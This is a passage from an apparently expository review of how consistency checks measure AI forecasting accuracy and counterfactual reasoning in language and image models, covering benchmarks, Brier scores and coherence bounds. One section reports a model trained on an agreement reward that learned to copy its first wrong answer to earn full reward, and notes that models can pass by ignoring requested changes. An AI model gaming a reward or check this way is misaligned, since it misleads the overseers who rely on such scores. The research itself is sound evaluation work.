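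Even a solid correlation between consistency and forecasting accuracy could arise simply because better models are better at everything. Paleka and colleagues acknowledge this. For comparison, they correlated the models' Brier scores with their error rates on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam in many academic subjects that does not measure consistency. The correlations were 0.55 on the questions from forecasting sites and 0.38 on the news questions.

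The combined arbitrage score hardly improves on that, but the combined frequentist score does (0.85 and 0.66), as does the conditional check alone (0.92 and 0.71). However, an exam score is a crude measure of ability, and the researchers could match exam scores to their forecasters only approximately.

Differences in training dates also make the results harder to interpret, because a model with more recent training data has more information about the events in question and may get a better Brier score without being more consistent.

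One way to settle the matter would be to compare forecasters that have the same general ability but differ in consistency. Another is to make one forecaster more consistent and see whether its accuracy improves. Paleka and colleagues tried this in a small trial and found no reliable gain. If two unfamiliar forecasters differ greatly on the conditional checks, the correlation is a reason to prefer the more consistent one, other things being equal, but it doesn't justify estimating a model's accuracy from its consistency score.

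### Questions that resolve in 2028

A stand-in for accuracy is useful mainly when answers are slow to arrive, so Paleka and colleagues also built a benchmark of forecasts that no one could score for years. Its 900 questions, written by a language model in the autumn of 2024, are about events up to or during 2028, such as whether Australia's economy will grow by at least 3% a year for three years running, or whether Switzerland will hold a referendum on joining the European Union. The researchers used these questions to make 3,000 sets, 300 for each of the ten checks.

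The test covered only one forecaster, GPT-4o with step-by-step reasoning. It broke the rule in 49% of the negation sets, 66% of the conditional sets and 7% of the consequence sets. These figures serve as a baseline because there are no others to compare them to.

A model that sees the benchmark's questions during training can't memorise the correct answers, because none exist yet. But a developer could still train a model to answer these particular questions consistently, so Paleka and colleagues suggest that a future version should keep some questions secret.

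The questions are also getting easier. A model trained on data from 2026 already knows how Australia's economy did in the first part of the period, whereas GPT-4o had to predict it. Testers should therefore compare only models with similar training dates, or drop the questions that events have already settled. Once the remaining answers are in, anyone who has saved the forecasts can check whether the models that were most consistent in 2024 were also the most accurate over several years. The 2024 questions could not show this because they all resolved within months.

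### Newer models, asked together and asked apart

Two more recent studies seem to disagree about how consistent newer models are. In *LLM-as-a-Prophet*, Yang, Mahns and colleagues (2025) introduced Prophet Arena, a live benchmark that takes its events from the prediction market Kalshi. They scored 21 models on two of the rules above. The first is that when exactly one of several outcomes must happen, their probabilities should add up to 100%. The second is that a broader outcome should be at least as likely as a narrower one it includes, so Bitcoin ending the year above $200,000 should be at least as likely as Bitcoin ending it above $220,000.

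The models' probabilities added up correctly in 99.3% to 99.6% of events with exclusive outcomes. For nested outcomes, the share of neighbouring pairs in the right order ranged from 90% for Grok-3-Mini to 99.9% for GPT-5 with high reasoning effort. Yang and colleagues describe these abilities as "largely mature" in most models.

In 2026, Yuan and colleagues tested a forecaster that combined web search with GPT-5.1, a slightly newer model, and got a very different result. The 1,587 test questions were published between May and July 2026. Before any correction, the probabilities of an event and its opposite typically added up to about 22 points more or less than 100%, and those for a set of exclusive alternatives were off by about 47. (These are square roots of the average squared gaps, which give extra weight to the worst cases.) The forecaster was also less accurate on the opposites than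 on the original questions, with a Brier score of 0.176 against 0.152. Each pair concerns the same event, so a consistent forecaster would have scored the same on both.

The main difference is how the two teams asked for forecasts. In Prophet Arena, a model receives every outcome of an event in one prompt and returns all the probabilities together, so it can check whether they add up. The prompt also contains current market prices, which are already close to consistent, so a model that copies them will pass a consistency check. Yuan and colleagues used separate sessions with separate web searches and blocked prediction-market sites.

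Two further runs by Yuan and colleagues support this explanation. In one, GPT-5.1 was given a group of related questions with its earlier forecasts and revised all the probabilities together, and the violations disappeared. In the other, it was given the group but revised one question at a time, and violations fell by only 18% for opposites and alternatives and 2% for nested events. Seeing the related questions was apparently not enough. However, the first prompt also stated the rules, so revising the forecasts together may not fully explain the improvement.

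Prophet Arena's own data hint at the same problem. In a separate experiment on five models, Yang and colleagues asked for the probability that each outcome would happen and the probability that it would not, then averaged the two. Averaging would have changed nothing if the answers had agreed, but it improved calibration in four of the five models, meaning that their probabilities matched the actual frequencies more closely. The researchers took this as evidence that models lean too far towards "yes".

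The scoring also differs, since Prophet Arena counts how often a rule holds, while Yuan and colleagues measure how far it fails. This explains much of the apparent disagreement on nested events. Yuan and colleagues' forecaster had an average shortfall of only 1.9 points per neighbouring pair, which would happen if nine pairs in ten were in order and the tenth was wrong by 19 points. The scoring difference can't explain the disagreement on exclusive alternatives, because totals that are usually right can't also be typically wrong by 47 points.

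High consistency scores in Prophet Arena are weak evidence of forecasting skill. DeepSeek-R1 had the best score for exclusive outcomes but the worst accuracy. Its Brier score of 0.303 was worse than that of a forecaster who always answered 50%. All 21 models scored between 99.3% and 99.6%, too narrow a range for the check to distinguish them.

When questions are asked separately, the remaining errors are partly random noise, which averaging reduces, and partly systematic. Yuan and colleagues got a 42% drop by averaging ten runs, which combines a 76% drop in squared error for opposites with a 21% drop for sets of alternatives. Pure noise would have fallen by 90%, so about 85% of the squared error for opposites was noise, compared with about a quarter for the alternatives. Even with unlimited runs, the totals for the alternatives would still miss 100% by about 41 points.

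Hedging could produce this pattern. Suppose three candidates have chances of 80%, 15% and 5%, and a forecaster moves each figure a third of the way towards 50%. Its answers are then 70%, 27% and 20%, which add up to 117%. With two alternatives, the same adjustment leaves the total at 100%, because the two shifts cancel.

Yuan and colleagues tried the opposite adjustment, pushing every forecast away from 50%, and the combined violations for opposites and alternatives rose by 28%. This is evidence against hedging as the main cause, but it isn't decisive because the adjustment also magnifies random errors.

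### How AI forecasters compare with people

There would be less need for consistency checks if people could still reliably spot a bad AI forecast. The gap between human and AI forecasters has changed quickly. Yuan and colleagues report that early language models, and GPT-4 by itself, fell far short of the combined forecasts of human crowds. A 2024 system built around GPT-4 came close to the crowd but did not beat it. In May 2025, Metaculus published the results of a contest between its professional forecasters and AI systems under a title that included "Pro Forecasters Crush Bots".

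By October 2025, the best models were about as accurate as at least one kind of crowd, the traders in a market. Over 1,367 events in Prophet Arena, GPT-5 had a Brier score of 0.184 and the market prices had a score of 0.187, a difference well within the margin of error. But GPT-5 could see those prices when it made its forecasts, so some of its accuracy came from the traders. Betting a dollar on each question according to its forecasts would have returned about 94 cents per dollar, and no model broke even. About three quarters of the events were sports fixtures, and the comparison was with market traders, not the best individual forecasters.

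Several leading models beat the market when an event was still far off, but the market overtook them as the event approached and traders reacted to the news.

In 2026, Yuan and colleagues wrote that AI forecasting systems "are now competitive with expert human forecasters". This is a judgment about the field, since their own experiments include no human forecasters. Together with the Prophet Arena result, it makes rough parity plausible, but it doesn't establish that AI has caught up with the best human forecasters. Live contests track the current standing, including the Metaculus series and ForecastBench, the benchmark from which Yuan and colleagues took their questions.

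Even when an AI forecaster is only about as accurate as human experts, an expert's disagreement with it about an election no longer shows which of them is wrong. The result will show this if the election is next month, but for an event in 2035, a consistency check may be the only test available.

Consistency checks will probably become harder to use well. A few hundred ordinary questions are enough to show GPT-5.1 contradicting itself, but the chess engine Leela, which is much further ahead of its human judges, made large mistakes in only a fraction of a percent of positions. Fluri and colleagues expect that as models improve, some of these errors will become so rare that only a deliberate search, like their genetic algorithm, will find them.

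## Results on AI answers to counterfactual questions

Consistency checks matter more for counterfactual questions than for forecasts, because only forecasts can eventually be checked against what happens. Researchers have run such checks on language models' answers to altered maths and programming problems, and on pictures that image generators have redrawn with one attribute changed.

### Changing a question and changing it back

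In the test for double counterfactual consistency, a model that changes a question and then undoes the change should return to its first answer. Lin and colleagues ran this test on six open models: Meta's Llama 3.1 8B and Llama 3.2 3B, Microsoft's Phi-4 and Phi-3.5 Mini, and Alibaba's Qwen3 8B and Qwen3 4B. All six are small and well behind the strongest systems of 2026.

The questions came from three existing collections. GSM8K contains school word problems, MATH contains competition problems, and CruxEval gives the model a short Python function and asks for a missing input or output. A model's consistency score is the share of problems on which its first and last answers match. The researchers also measured accuracy for comparison, asking each question twice and accepting an answer only if both responses agreed.

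Consistency and accuracy were somewhat correlated, but the relation depended on the task. Most models were more accurate than consistent on the school problems, but they were generally more consistent than accurate on code. Both scores were low on the competition problems.

Lin and colleagues take the school result as a sign that models have memorised GSM8K, a well-known benchmark from 2021, and can recall answers that they could not work out. But the consistency test also requires the model to write a change and then undo it. In one transcript, Phi-4 works out that a child with 62 toys, 48 of them known, must have 14 bouncy balls. It raises the total to 70 and correctly gets 22. To undo this, it restores the total to 62 but also removes two stuffed animals, and correctly gets 16 for the altered problem. Qwen3 8B made the same kind of mistake in a problem about sunscreen, where it restored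 the original schedule but doubled the size of the bottle. Both models failed the test because they did not undo the change properly, which is not evidence of memorisation.

The code result has a simpler explanation. If a model's first and last answers match on more problems than it gets right, some of the matching answers must be wrong. The test allows this by design, which Lin and colleagues see as an advantage because the test can then measure a model's grasp of changes separately from its general accuracy.

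### Passing by ignoring the change

The test never scores the middle answer, so a model that ignores every "suppose" can pass every problem without being able to answer any counterfactual question. In the bakery problem from the section on writing question sets, such a model would answer 24, 24 and 24, although the middle answer should be 30.

The test checks the middle answer indirectly if the model works forward from that answer to the last one. Lin and colleagues argue that the test does this because the last answer depends on the middle one. But the original question is still in the prompt, so a model can answer it again without using its middle answer.

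A tester can close this gap by choosing changes that must alter the answer. If a bakery bakes more trays and sells the same fraction of its rolls, it must have more left over, and the tester can know this without calculating how many. The share of such changes that move the answer in the right direction is worth reporting alongside the consistency score. A model that ignores every change would score zero on this measure.

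### Sampling until the answers agree

The test doesn't need known correct answers, so a system can run it while in use. Lin and colleagues had each model discard any response whose first and last answers differed and try again until they matched. This took 3.97 attempts on average across all their experiments. Each attempt contains three answers, so the method generates about twelve answers per question. If every attempt had the same chance of matching, that chance was about one in four. If a few hard questions used up most of the retries, the chance was higher for most questions.

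To find out whether sampling until agreement made the answers more accurate, the researchers tested it on altered versions of the school maths and code problems. One set of maths problems contained irrelevant information, and another contained an extra condition that changed the solution. In the code problems, a program had replaced a piece of text in the function with random characters. The researchers compared the method with asking the question directly and with adding two worked examples to the prompt.

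Accuracy improved substantially on both sets of maths problems, except for the Qwen models on the problems with irrelevant information. The method normally relies on worked examples to show the model the format, and these examples made Qwen much worse on those problems. When the researchers replaced the examples with plain instructions, Qwen did better on both sets than with either alternative.

On the altered code problems, the Llama models improved, and the Phi and Qwen models got worse. Lin and colleagues suggest that these problems already contain a counterfactual, so a model may struggle to invent another one and undo it. On the original school problems, the method brought little or no gain over worked examples. On the original code problems, it helped the Llama models and Phi-3.5 Mini.

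The Llama models were also the only ones whose consistency was far higher than their accuracy on code. Lin and colleagues suggest that such a gap may show which models the method can help, but the evidence is weak because it comes from only two models in one family.

### Agreement as a training reward

The researchers also used the test as a training reward. They fine-tuned each model on a batch of test problems, without giving it the correct answers, and rewarded it whenever its first and last answers matched. On the altered maths problems, this worked slightly better than sampling until the answers agreed.

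But a model can also earn the reward by copying its first answer. Lin and colleagues found an example in Llama 3.2 3B when they deliberately trained it for longer than usual. In the problem, Sherry is 25, Sydney is twice as old, and Randolph is five years older than Sydney. Randolph will reveal his age only if he is at least 63 years older than Sydney, and otherwise the answer is 0. He is five years older, so the answer is 0.

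The model answered 55, reasoning that 55 is at least 63. It then changed the rule so that Randolph would give a random number if he did not meet the condition, and answered that his age could not be determined. Instead of undoing the change, it restated the changed rule and answered 55 again. The response earns the full reward because the two 55s match, even though the first answer is wrong.

Lin and colleagues recommend stopping the training early. The agreement rate can't show when to stop, because copying raises it just as real improvement does. A developer would need some problems with known answers to see when accuracy starts to fall.

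### Scoring pairs of answers against the truth

Another approach is to score the counterfactual answer itself, which requires knowing the correct answer. *Reasoning Elicitation in Language Models via Counterfactual Feedback* (Hüyük, Xu and colleagues, 2024) does this for questions about whether a cause was necessary or sufficient. A drug was necessary for a patient's recovery if she took it and recovered, but would not have recovered without it. It would have been sufficient if she did not take it and did not recover, but would have recovered with it.

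Whether a drug was necessary for a patient's recovery depends on what happened and what would have happened without the drug. Models with the same error rates on these two questions can differ in how often they are wrong about necessity. Suppose 100 patients all recovered because of the drug, and two models each get 20% of the factual answers and 20% of the counterfactual answers wrong. If one model makes both mistakes about the same 20 patients, it is wrong about necessity for 20 people, while if the other makes them about different patients, it is wrong for 40.

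A model's answers can also give the right overall share of patients who needed the drug while being wrong about individual patients, for example by implying that the drug was necessary for one patient and unnecessary for another when the reverse is true. Hüyük and colleagues therefore check each patient separately. The model's two answers about a patient imply that the drug was necessary, that it was not, or that the question does not arise because she did not take it or did not recover. The necessity inconsistency rate is the share of patients for whom this verdict differs from the true one. The sufficiency inconsistency rate works in the same way.

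These rates measure accuracy, despite their name. The two answers about a patient can't contradict each other, because all four combinations of recovering or not with the drug and without it are possible response types. A consistency check therefore can't find errors in such a pair, so the researchers need cases where a known causal model gives the true answers, and a doctor asking about a real patient has no such model.

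The two rates also miss some errors. If the model correctly says that an untreated patient recovered, its answer about whether she would have recovered with the drug affects neither rate. Hüyük and colleagues add two measures, absent necessity and absent sufficiency, for the cases that necessity and sufficiency leave out. In the drug example, these are the cases where the drug did harm or would have done harm, which a tester in medicine can hardly ignore.

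### The axioms as distances between pictures

Nobody can look up the true altered picture to check an image generator's output, but a tester can at least see whether the new picture has the requested attribute. *Measuring axiomatic soundness of counterfactual image models* turns three axioms into measurements. Effectiveness, as before, is how well the new picture matches the request according to a predictor. Composition is the distance between the original and the picture returned when no change is requested. Reversibility is the distance between the original and the picture that results from changing an attribute and then changing it back. Both distances are based on the differences between corresponding pixels, so lower is better.

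Reversibility has a narrower meaning here than in the axiom, which concerns feedback loops. Changing a picture and then changing it back must restore the original only if the picture and its attributes together determine all the background conditions. For example, even a perfect generator may be unable to recover the colours of a photograph it has turned black and white. The paper assumes that this problem doesn't arise in its experiments, but warns that it is hard to rule out for most real pictures.

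The simplest experiment used handwritten digits in various colours and asked each generator to change the digit. Two generators in the table were deliberately useless baselines. One returned the original picture whatever the request, and the other drew a new picture with the requested attributes without using the original. The two serious generators were a variational autoencoder, which compresses the picture into a short code and redraws it from that code, and a generative adversarial network, which learns to make pictures that a second network, trained to detect fakes, classifies as real.

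| Generator | Composition distance | Reversibility distance | Shows the requested digit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Returns the original | 0.00 | 0.00 | 10.5% |
| Ignores the original | 19.04 | 19.04 | 97.1% |
| Variational autoencoder | 5.98 | 7.67 | 98.7% |
| Generative adversarial network | 4.92 | 9.22 | 94.3% |

The generator that returns the picture unchanged gets perfect scores for composition and reversibility. It shows the requested digit about one time in ten, because about one request in ten is for the digit already in the picture.

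Testers often also check that attributes nobody asked to change have stayed the same, but this doesn't expose the generator that ignores the request either. When asked for a new colour, it still produced the correct digit 99.2% of the time. Only its colour error, 33 points on a scale of 100, revealed the problem. Effectiveness therefore has to be read together with the other two scores. Effectiveness alone would rank the generator that ignores the original above the adversarial network and close behind the autoencoder, while the other two scores alone would rank the generator that ignores the request first.

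The autoencoder's errors build up when the composition test is repeated. After one request for no change, its picture was 5.98 away from the original. After ten such requests in a row, the distance was 17.36, close to the 19.04 for the generator that never used the original. Each step changes the picture only a little, but ten steps remove most of what distinguished it from other pictures.

### Real generators that barely respond

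Generators can learn to leave their input unchanged because of how developers train them. Wu, McConnell and Iriondo (2024), in *Counterfactual Generative Modeling with Variational Causal Inference*, explain that a model trained only to reproduce its input can reach a low training error without using the requested change, because it already has the full input.

To fix this, they compare each altered output with real examples. If a cell received one drug and the model predicts how it would have looked under another, the prediction should resemble cells of the same type that did receive the other drug. Used alone, this comparison could push the model to the opposite extreme, where it loses the cell's individual features and produces a typical cell. A second term in the training therefore requires that those features can still be recovered from the altered version.

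*Diffusion Counterfactual Generation with Semantic Abduction*, by Rasal, Kori and colleagues (2025), gives an example of a serious generator with this problem. The paper compares six systems on changing handwritten digits. An earlier system called DiffSCM had the best reversibility, with a distance of 1.31 against 2.53 for the next best (lower is better), and the second-best composition. But only 17% of its pictures showed the requested digit, compared with between 92% and almost 100% for the other five systems. Adding up the two distances would still put DiffSCM first. Rasal and colleagues conclude that it preserved the originals well because it often failed to change them.

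Even among working generators, better effectiveness tends to come with worse results on the other scores. Rasal and colleagues used a setting called guidance, which makes a generator follow the request more closely. Doubling it in one of their systems raised effectiveness from 97.5% to 99.9%, but also raised the composition distance from 0.34 to 1.20 and the reversibility distance from 2.53 to 3.17.

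*Measuring axiomatic soundness of counterfactual image models* reports the same trade-off for photographs of faces. When the generator inferred all 42 of its hidden variables from the original photograph, it preserved the face well (a composition distance of 3.7) but was worse at adding or removing a smile (an effectiveness score of 0.85 out of 1). When it inferred only eight, effectiveness rose to 0.93, but it preserved the face less well (a composition distance of 20.9). A developer who reported only one of these scores could pick the setting that makes the system look best.

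A generator that doesn't use the original picture can also get a good composition score. The paper tested this on computer-drawn scenes that are fully determined by six attributes, such as wall colour and object shape. The autoencoder's distance was 1.62 after one request for no change and the same after ten. It could redraw each scene from the attributes alone, because there was no other detail to preserve. Composition is therefore a useful test only if the pictures differ in ways that the listed attributes don't cover.

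Effectiveness also has a weakness, because it depends on the predictor. The researchers created a version of the coloured-digit data in which each digit usually had its own colour. A predictor trained on those pictures recognised 90.7% of digits, against 99.2% for one trained on unbiased pictures. Rebalancing the biased training data raised accuracy to 96.7%. The ranking of the generators barely changed, so a flawed predictor may still be good enough for comparing systems, though less so for judging a single system.

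### Stricter tests of composition

*Counterfactual Identifiability via Dynamic Optimal Transport* suggests harder tests than asking the generator to make no change. One compares changing a picture from a to b and then from b to c with changing it directly from a to c. Another compares making several changes one at a time with making them all at once. The paper reports the no-change test instead, so that its results are comparable with earlier work.

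The test with an intermediate step is more general, because it becomes a reversal test when c equals a. It still can't replace a test of effectiveness. A generator that always returns the original passes perfectly, because both routes end at the same unchanged picture. A generator that ignores the original also passes if it always draws the same picture for the same attributes, though the simple test would catch it.

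The paper also includes an experiment in which the true counterfactuals are known, so the axiom scores can be compared with the real error. Each case is an ellipse with a hidden shape. The model is given one point on the ellipse and its angle, and must predict where the point would have been at any other angle. The researchers trained four versions of their model and measured composition and reversibility across 20 repetitions.

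| Version | Composition distance | Reversibility distance | True error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Energy-based flow | 27.86 | 39.15 | 2.32% |
| Standard flow | 27.99 | 39.39 | 2.30% |
| Energy-based flow with optimal transport | 0.66 | 1.06 | 0.93% |
| Standard flow with optimal transport | 0.62 | 1.02 | 0.76% |

Optimal transport here makes the model's changes follow straighter paths, which are easier to retrace. The two versions that use it have both better axiom scores and smaller true errors, but the axiom scores exaggerate the improvement. Optimal transport cut the standard flow's composition distance to about a forty-fifth, but its true error only to a third. These results come from four versions of one model on one artificial problem, so they can't establish a general relationship between axiom scores and true error.

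### The gap for language models

Image researchers can now report all three scores for a new generator almost routinely. Nothing similar exists for language models, although far more people ask them counterfactual questions. Lin and colleagues, in a study published in February 2026, review several kinds of related work. Some benchmarks, such as CounterBench, have known correct answers. Language models did little better than chance on CounterBench. Other studies test logical or deductive consistency. A 2025 method poses questions about the order of events, swaps "before" and "after", and requires the answers to agree.

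None of these is described as asking a model the sets of questions that test composition or reversibility. As of October 2026, there seems to be no published test that does this directly for the medical, legal or everyday questions people rely on AI to answer. The closest test, by Lin and colleagues, covers school maths, competition maths and short programs, on six small models.

Part of the reason may be practical. An image researcher can request "no change" thousands of times and compute the distance between the output and the original, while someone testing a language model has to write questions whose wording preserves the intended relation. A tester who finds that an assistant breaks composition on 10% of questions about patients therefore has no published figure to compare it with. The best available comparison is to put the same questions to several other models, along with the controls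 for effectiveness, so that a model that ignores the changes doesn't score best.

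## How much error the checks can catch

If an assistant violates composition on 10% of question sets about patients, each of those sets contains at least one wrong answer. With three answers per set and no answer used in more than one set, at least 3.3% of the answers must be wrong. The real share may be much higher, because a set with three wrong answers still counts as one violation, and a set whose wrong answers are consistent with each other counts as none.

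### The smallest error that fits the answers

When the answers are probabilities, at least one of them must be off by at least the sure-loss score. Suppose the bettor places the best possible bets against the AI, with a total stake of 1, and is sure to win at least L, the sure-loss score. The bettor then also wins at least L on average over the real patients, whose response types follow the true shares. To get that average, multiply each stake by the gap between the true probability and the AI's, then add the results. Because the stakes add up to at most 1, this sum can't exceed the largest error in the AI's answers, so at least one answer is off by L or more.

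For the earlier answers of 70%, 30% and 35%, this minimum is 1.67 percentage points. Andrews and Sarkar (2026) prove in *Dutch Books for Language Models* that nobody can raise this minimum without more information, because the score always equals the largest gap between the AI's answers and the nearest coherent set. Here that set is 68.3%, 31.7% and 36.7%. If those were the true shares, each of the AI's answers would be off by only 1.67 points.

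The minimum can be large or tiny. Andrews and Sarkar asked 15 language models about the next day's return on a stock, which could fall into four ranges. They asked each model 14 questions in separate sessions, one question for every way of grouping the ranges. The average score was 0.199 for Mistral Small 3.2, so typically at least one of its 14 answers was 20 points off. For GPT-OSS-120B, the score was 0.002, or a fifth of a point. Yet the Brier scores of all 15 models fell between 0.197 and 0.216, so GPT-OSS-120B's tiny minimum clearly doesn't show that its errors were tiny. Even a perfect forecaster would have a poor Brier score here, though, because stock returns are mostly chance.

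A violation on a single case doesn't prove that the AI's probabilities are off in the long run. Kato (2026), in *Sharp and Stable Label-Free Calibration Certificates from Logical Coherence*, gives an example, adapted here to patients. Half of the patients recover. When asked whether a patient will recover, the AI says 0% or 100% and is always right, but when asked whether the same patient will fail to recover, it always says 50%. The two answers add up to 50% or 150% when they should add up to 100%. But taken separately, the answers to each question are calibrated, since half of the patients do fail to recover.

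Averages provide a stricter check, because Kato proves that if the answers to every question are calibrated, the average answers must be coherent. In the example, the averages are 50% and 50%. Kato also cites an audit of Jev, a commercial model that returns probabilities instead of text. When the auditors asked about three mutually exclusive labels one at a time, the probabilities added up to 114% on average, so Jev must have been miscalibrated on at least one of the three questions.

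### A better set of answers always exists

For any incoherent set of answers, there is also a coherent set that gets a better total Brier score whatever happens. De Finetti proved this, and in 1998 the philosopher James Joyce used a similar theorem to argue that beliefs should obey the laws of probability even if nobody bets on them. *Probabilistic coherence and proper scoring rules* (2007) extends the result to other proper scores, which reward forecasters for stating the probability they actually believe. It also proves the converse, that no other set of answers does at least as well as a coherent set in every outcome.

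Suppose an AI assigns 90% probability to an event and 50% to its negation. The total is 40 points too high, and the nearest coherent answers are 70% and 30%, each 20 points lower.

| What happens | Answers | Squared error, event | Squared error, negation | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The event occurs | 90% and 50% | 0.01 | 0.25 | 0.26 |
| The event occurs | 70% and 30% | 0.09 | 0.09 | 0.18 |
| The event does not occur | 90% and 50% | 0.81 | 0.25 | 1.06 |
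| The event does not occur | 70% and 30% | 0.49 | 0.49 | 0.98 |

The total falls by 0.08 either way because each possible outcome is a corner of the solid of coherent answers. Moving the AI's answers to the nearest point of the solid reduces their squared distance to every corner by at least the square of the distance moved, which here is 0.2² + 0.2² = 0.08.

The guarantee covers only the total for the two answers, and in each outcome one of them gets worse. If the event occurs, anyone who asked only about it would have been better off with the original 90%.

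The theorem holds for every possible outcome, so it also applies to counterfactual questions, where nobody ever sees the outcome. Schervish, Seidenfeld and Kadane (2014), in *Dominating countably many forecasts*, show that it holds for a large class of proper scores, even when each answer has a different one, so a tester can penalize errors about a rare side effect more heavily than errors about a recovery. *Necessary and Sufficient Conditions for Domination Results for Proper Scoring Rules* (2021) discusses versions that don't require the total score to be a sum of separate scores.

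The guaranteed gain is usually small because it depends on the square of the violation. For the answers 70%, 30% and 35%, it is 0.0008. When Yuan and colleagues' GPT-5.1 forecaster gave probabilities for an event and its opposite, they typically added up to 22 points more or less than 100%. Its Brier scores on the two kinds of question add up to 0.328, and the theorem guarantees a reduction of about 0.023, or 7%. Some of the remaining 93% comes from chance, which no forecaster could avoid, and the rest is error that this check can't detect.

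### Errors that cancel and errors that show

Suppose the true probability of recovery with a drug is 70%. An AI that underrates the drug says 60%, and then says 40% for the chance of not recovering. The first answer is 10 points too low and the second is 10 points too high, so they still add up to 100%.

In general, the violation for an event and its negation is the sum of the two errors. If each error has a spread (standard deviation) of s and the correlation between them is r, the violation has a variance of

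s² + s² + 2rs² = 2s²(1 + r).

This is how large the violations are when each answer has an error spread of 10 points:

| Correlation r | How it could arise | Spread of the violation |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | The AI leans the same way on both questions, for example towards "yes" | 20 points |
| 0 | The AI makes a separate mistake on each question | 14 points |
| −0.9 | One wrong belief causes most of both errors | 4.5 points |
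| −1 | One wrong belief causes all of both errors | 0 |

The errors are the same size in every row. The check easily catches a lean towards "yes" and catches separate mistakes quite well, but it misses a systematic error completely. An AI that gets its answer for the negation by subtracting its first answer from 100% always falls in the last row, however wrong the first answer is.

A model can make separate mistakes on different questions and still repeat each one on every run. In five runs of Andrews and Sarkar's test, GPT-OSS-120B gave the same answer every time to 95% of the questions. Its contradictions therefore came mostly from stable errors that differed from one question to the next, and asking the questions again would not remove them.

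Violation rates can rank two models in the wrong order. If one model has an error spread of 10 points and r = 0, its violations have a spread of 14 points. If another has an error spread of 30 points and r = −0.9, its violations have a spread of 13 points. The second model's errors are three times as large, but it looks slightly more consistent.

If r is unknown, the spread of the violations gives only a minimum for the error spread. Since r is at most 1, that minimum is half the violation spread. The same holds for typical sizes, so the 22-point violations of Yuan and colleagues' forecaster imply a typical error of at least 11 points. To estimate the error spread, the tester has to assume a value for r. A violation spread of 14 points means an error spread of 10 points if r = 0 and 32 if r = −0.9. As r approaches −1, the error spread could be as large as probabilities allow.

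Yes/no answers work in the same way. In the bookshop test, if the battery would have started the sprinkler, composition requires the same answer to questions 2 and 3. Suppose an AI gets each of them wrong 20% of the time. If the mistakes are independent, the answers disagree in 32% of cases. If they have a correlation of 0.9, perhaps because the AI is often wrong about what water does to books, the answers disagree in only 3.2%. (The dangerous correlation is positive here because the two correct answers are the same, whereas the correct answers for an event and its negation move in opposite directions.)

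### The forecaster that always says 50%

A forecaster that answers 50% to every question uses no information about the world, yet it passes seven of the ten checks that Paleka and colleagues use. Its probabilities for an event and its negation add up to 100%, it gives two wordings of a question the same answer, and it never rates an event as more likely than its consequence. Its answers to "and" and "or" questions stay within their limits, since 50% is allowed for both. The and-or check requires the probabilities of two events to have the same sum as the probabilities of their "and" and their "or", and both sums are 100%. The expected-evidence check requires the probability of an event to be the weighted average of its probabilities if a second event does or doesn't happen, and all of these are 50%.

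Applying Paleka and colleagues' arbitrage metric, where 0.01 counts as a violation, shows how badly it fails the other three.

| Check | What the rule requires | What 50% everywhere gives | Arbitrage score |
|---|---|---|---|
| But | "P or Q" equals P plus "Q without P" | 50% against 100% | 0.170 |
| Conditional (Cond) | "Both" equals P times "Q given P" | 50% against 25% | 0.069 |
| Two-step conditional (CondCond) | "All three" equals the product of three answers | 50% against 12.5% | 0.185 |

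Averaged over all ten checks, the forecaster that knows nothing scores 0.042, which would have ranked it as more consistent than OpenAI's o1-mini, at 0.06. Paleka and colleagues expect that passing many different checks is hard without a consistent picture of the world, and the three failures partly support this. All three are large, so a tester who reports each check separately would spot this forecaster at once, while one who reports only the average would miss it.

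### More questions, and better-linked ones

Adding questions never lowers the sure-loss score, but many additions leave it unchanged. Kato shows that any set of probabilities is consistent if the events have no logical connection and none of them is certain or impossible, because the events could be independent coin tosses with exactly those probabilities.

Adding one linked question can expose an error that the other questions miss. Suppose the 50% forecaster is asked what share of patients would recover if treated, if untreated, only if treated and only if untreated. Its four answers of 50% are coherent, because they describe a drug that saves half of all patients and harms the other half. The tester then asks what share would recover either way, and the forecaster answers 50% again. The shares who recover only if treated, only if untreated and either way now add up to 150%. The score rises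 from 0 to 0.167, so at least one answer is off by about 17 points or more.

A question may also reveal no error until it is combined with another. An answer of 80% to "Will she recover?" proves no error by itself, and neither does 80% to "Will she fail to recover?", but together they imply an average error of at least 30 points. Kato points out that a tester therefore has no guarantee of finding a good set by adding questions one at a time, always choosing the one that raises the score most.

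Andrews and Sarkar tested the effect of linking questions while keeping their number at eight. Four questions asked how likely one stock's return was to fall in each range. The other four asked about combinations with a second stock. In the linked version, those four covered every way one of the first stock's ranges could occur, so their probabilities had to add up to that range's probability. In the dispersed version, each involved a different range, so no such sum applied. The linked sets scored 0.00097 higher on average, and 0.0021 higher in a similar test over two days. These differences are small, but GPT-OSS-120B scored only 0.002 on questions about a single day and stock.

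Counting equations gives a rough idea of how much error a question set can catch. With one drug and one outcome, there are four response types and 14 ways to group them, such as "recovers if treated" or "the drug makes no difference". The shares of any three types determine the fourth, so the 14 answers depend on only three numbers and must satisfy 11 independent equations. If the AI's errors are independent and equally large, the equations expose 11/14, or 79%, of the total squared error on average. Asking only about an event and its negation gives one equation for two answers, which exposes 50%.

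With three yes/no variables in a known order, there are 128 response types and 127 shares to determine, far more than most tests have questions. The only equations the answers then satisfy are those the tester deliberately built in, so it is better to ask a few complete groups of questions about one case than to spread the same number of questions over many cases.

These percentages apply only to independent errors. If an AI estimates that 50% of patients recover only because of the drug, when the true share is 30%, and works out its other 13 answers from that estimate, the 11 equations won't detect the error.

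### Comparing the minimum with the real error

Kato also measured how close such minimums come to the real error on tasks with known answers. Four small or specialised models sorted texts from two public collections, one with four categories and the other with 14. For each text, a model chose a category and answered separate questions, such as whether the text belonged to a category and whether it did not. There were 12 answers per text for the first collection and 47 for the second. The test combined the answers with bets like those in the sure-loss program and did not use the correct labels.

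In all seven comparisons that Kato completed, the method proved some miscalibration, and the minimum ranged from 2.9 to 19.4 points, averaged over the questions. In each comparison, the minimum was between about half and nine tenths of the actual calibration error, which Kato estimated using the correct labels. An eighth comparison, of Jev on the larger collection, had a pilot minimum of 0 and didn't meet the criterion for a full run.

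Detecting half to nine tenths of the calibration error is a lot for a test that uses no correct answers, but several things make the figure look better than it is. The questions were densely linked, and the models answered most of them separately, which makes errors that the checks can detect more likely. The estimates of the actual error were also imprecise. And calibration is only part of accuracy. If the four categories are equally common, a model that gives every text a 25% chance of being in each is perfectly calibrated and coherent, but useless for sorting the texts.

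Nobody seems to have made the same comparison for a language model's counterfactual answers. A tester could do it by describing cases from a known causal model in words, computing the true answers, and comparing the AI's largest error with the sure-loss score.

### Zero violations

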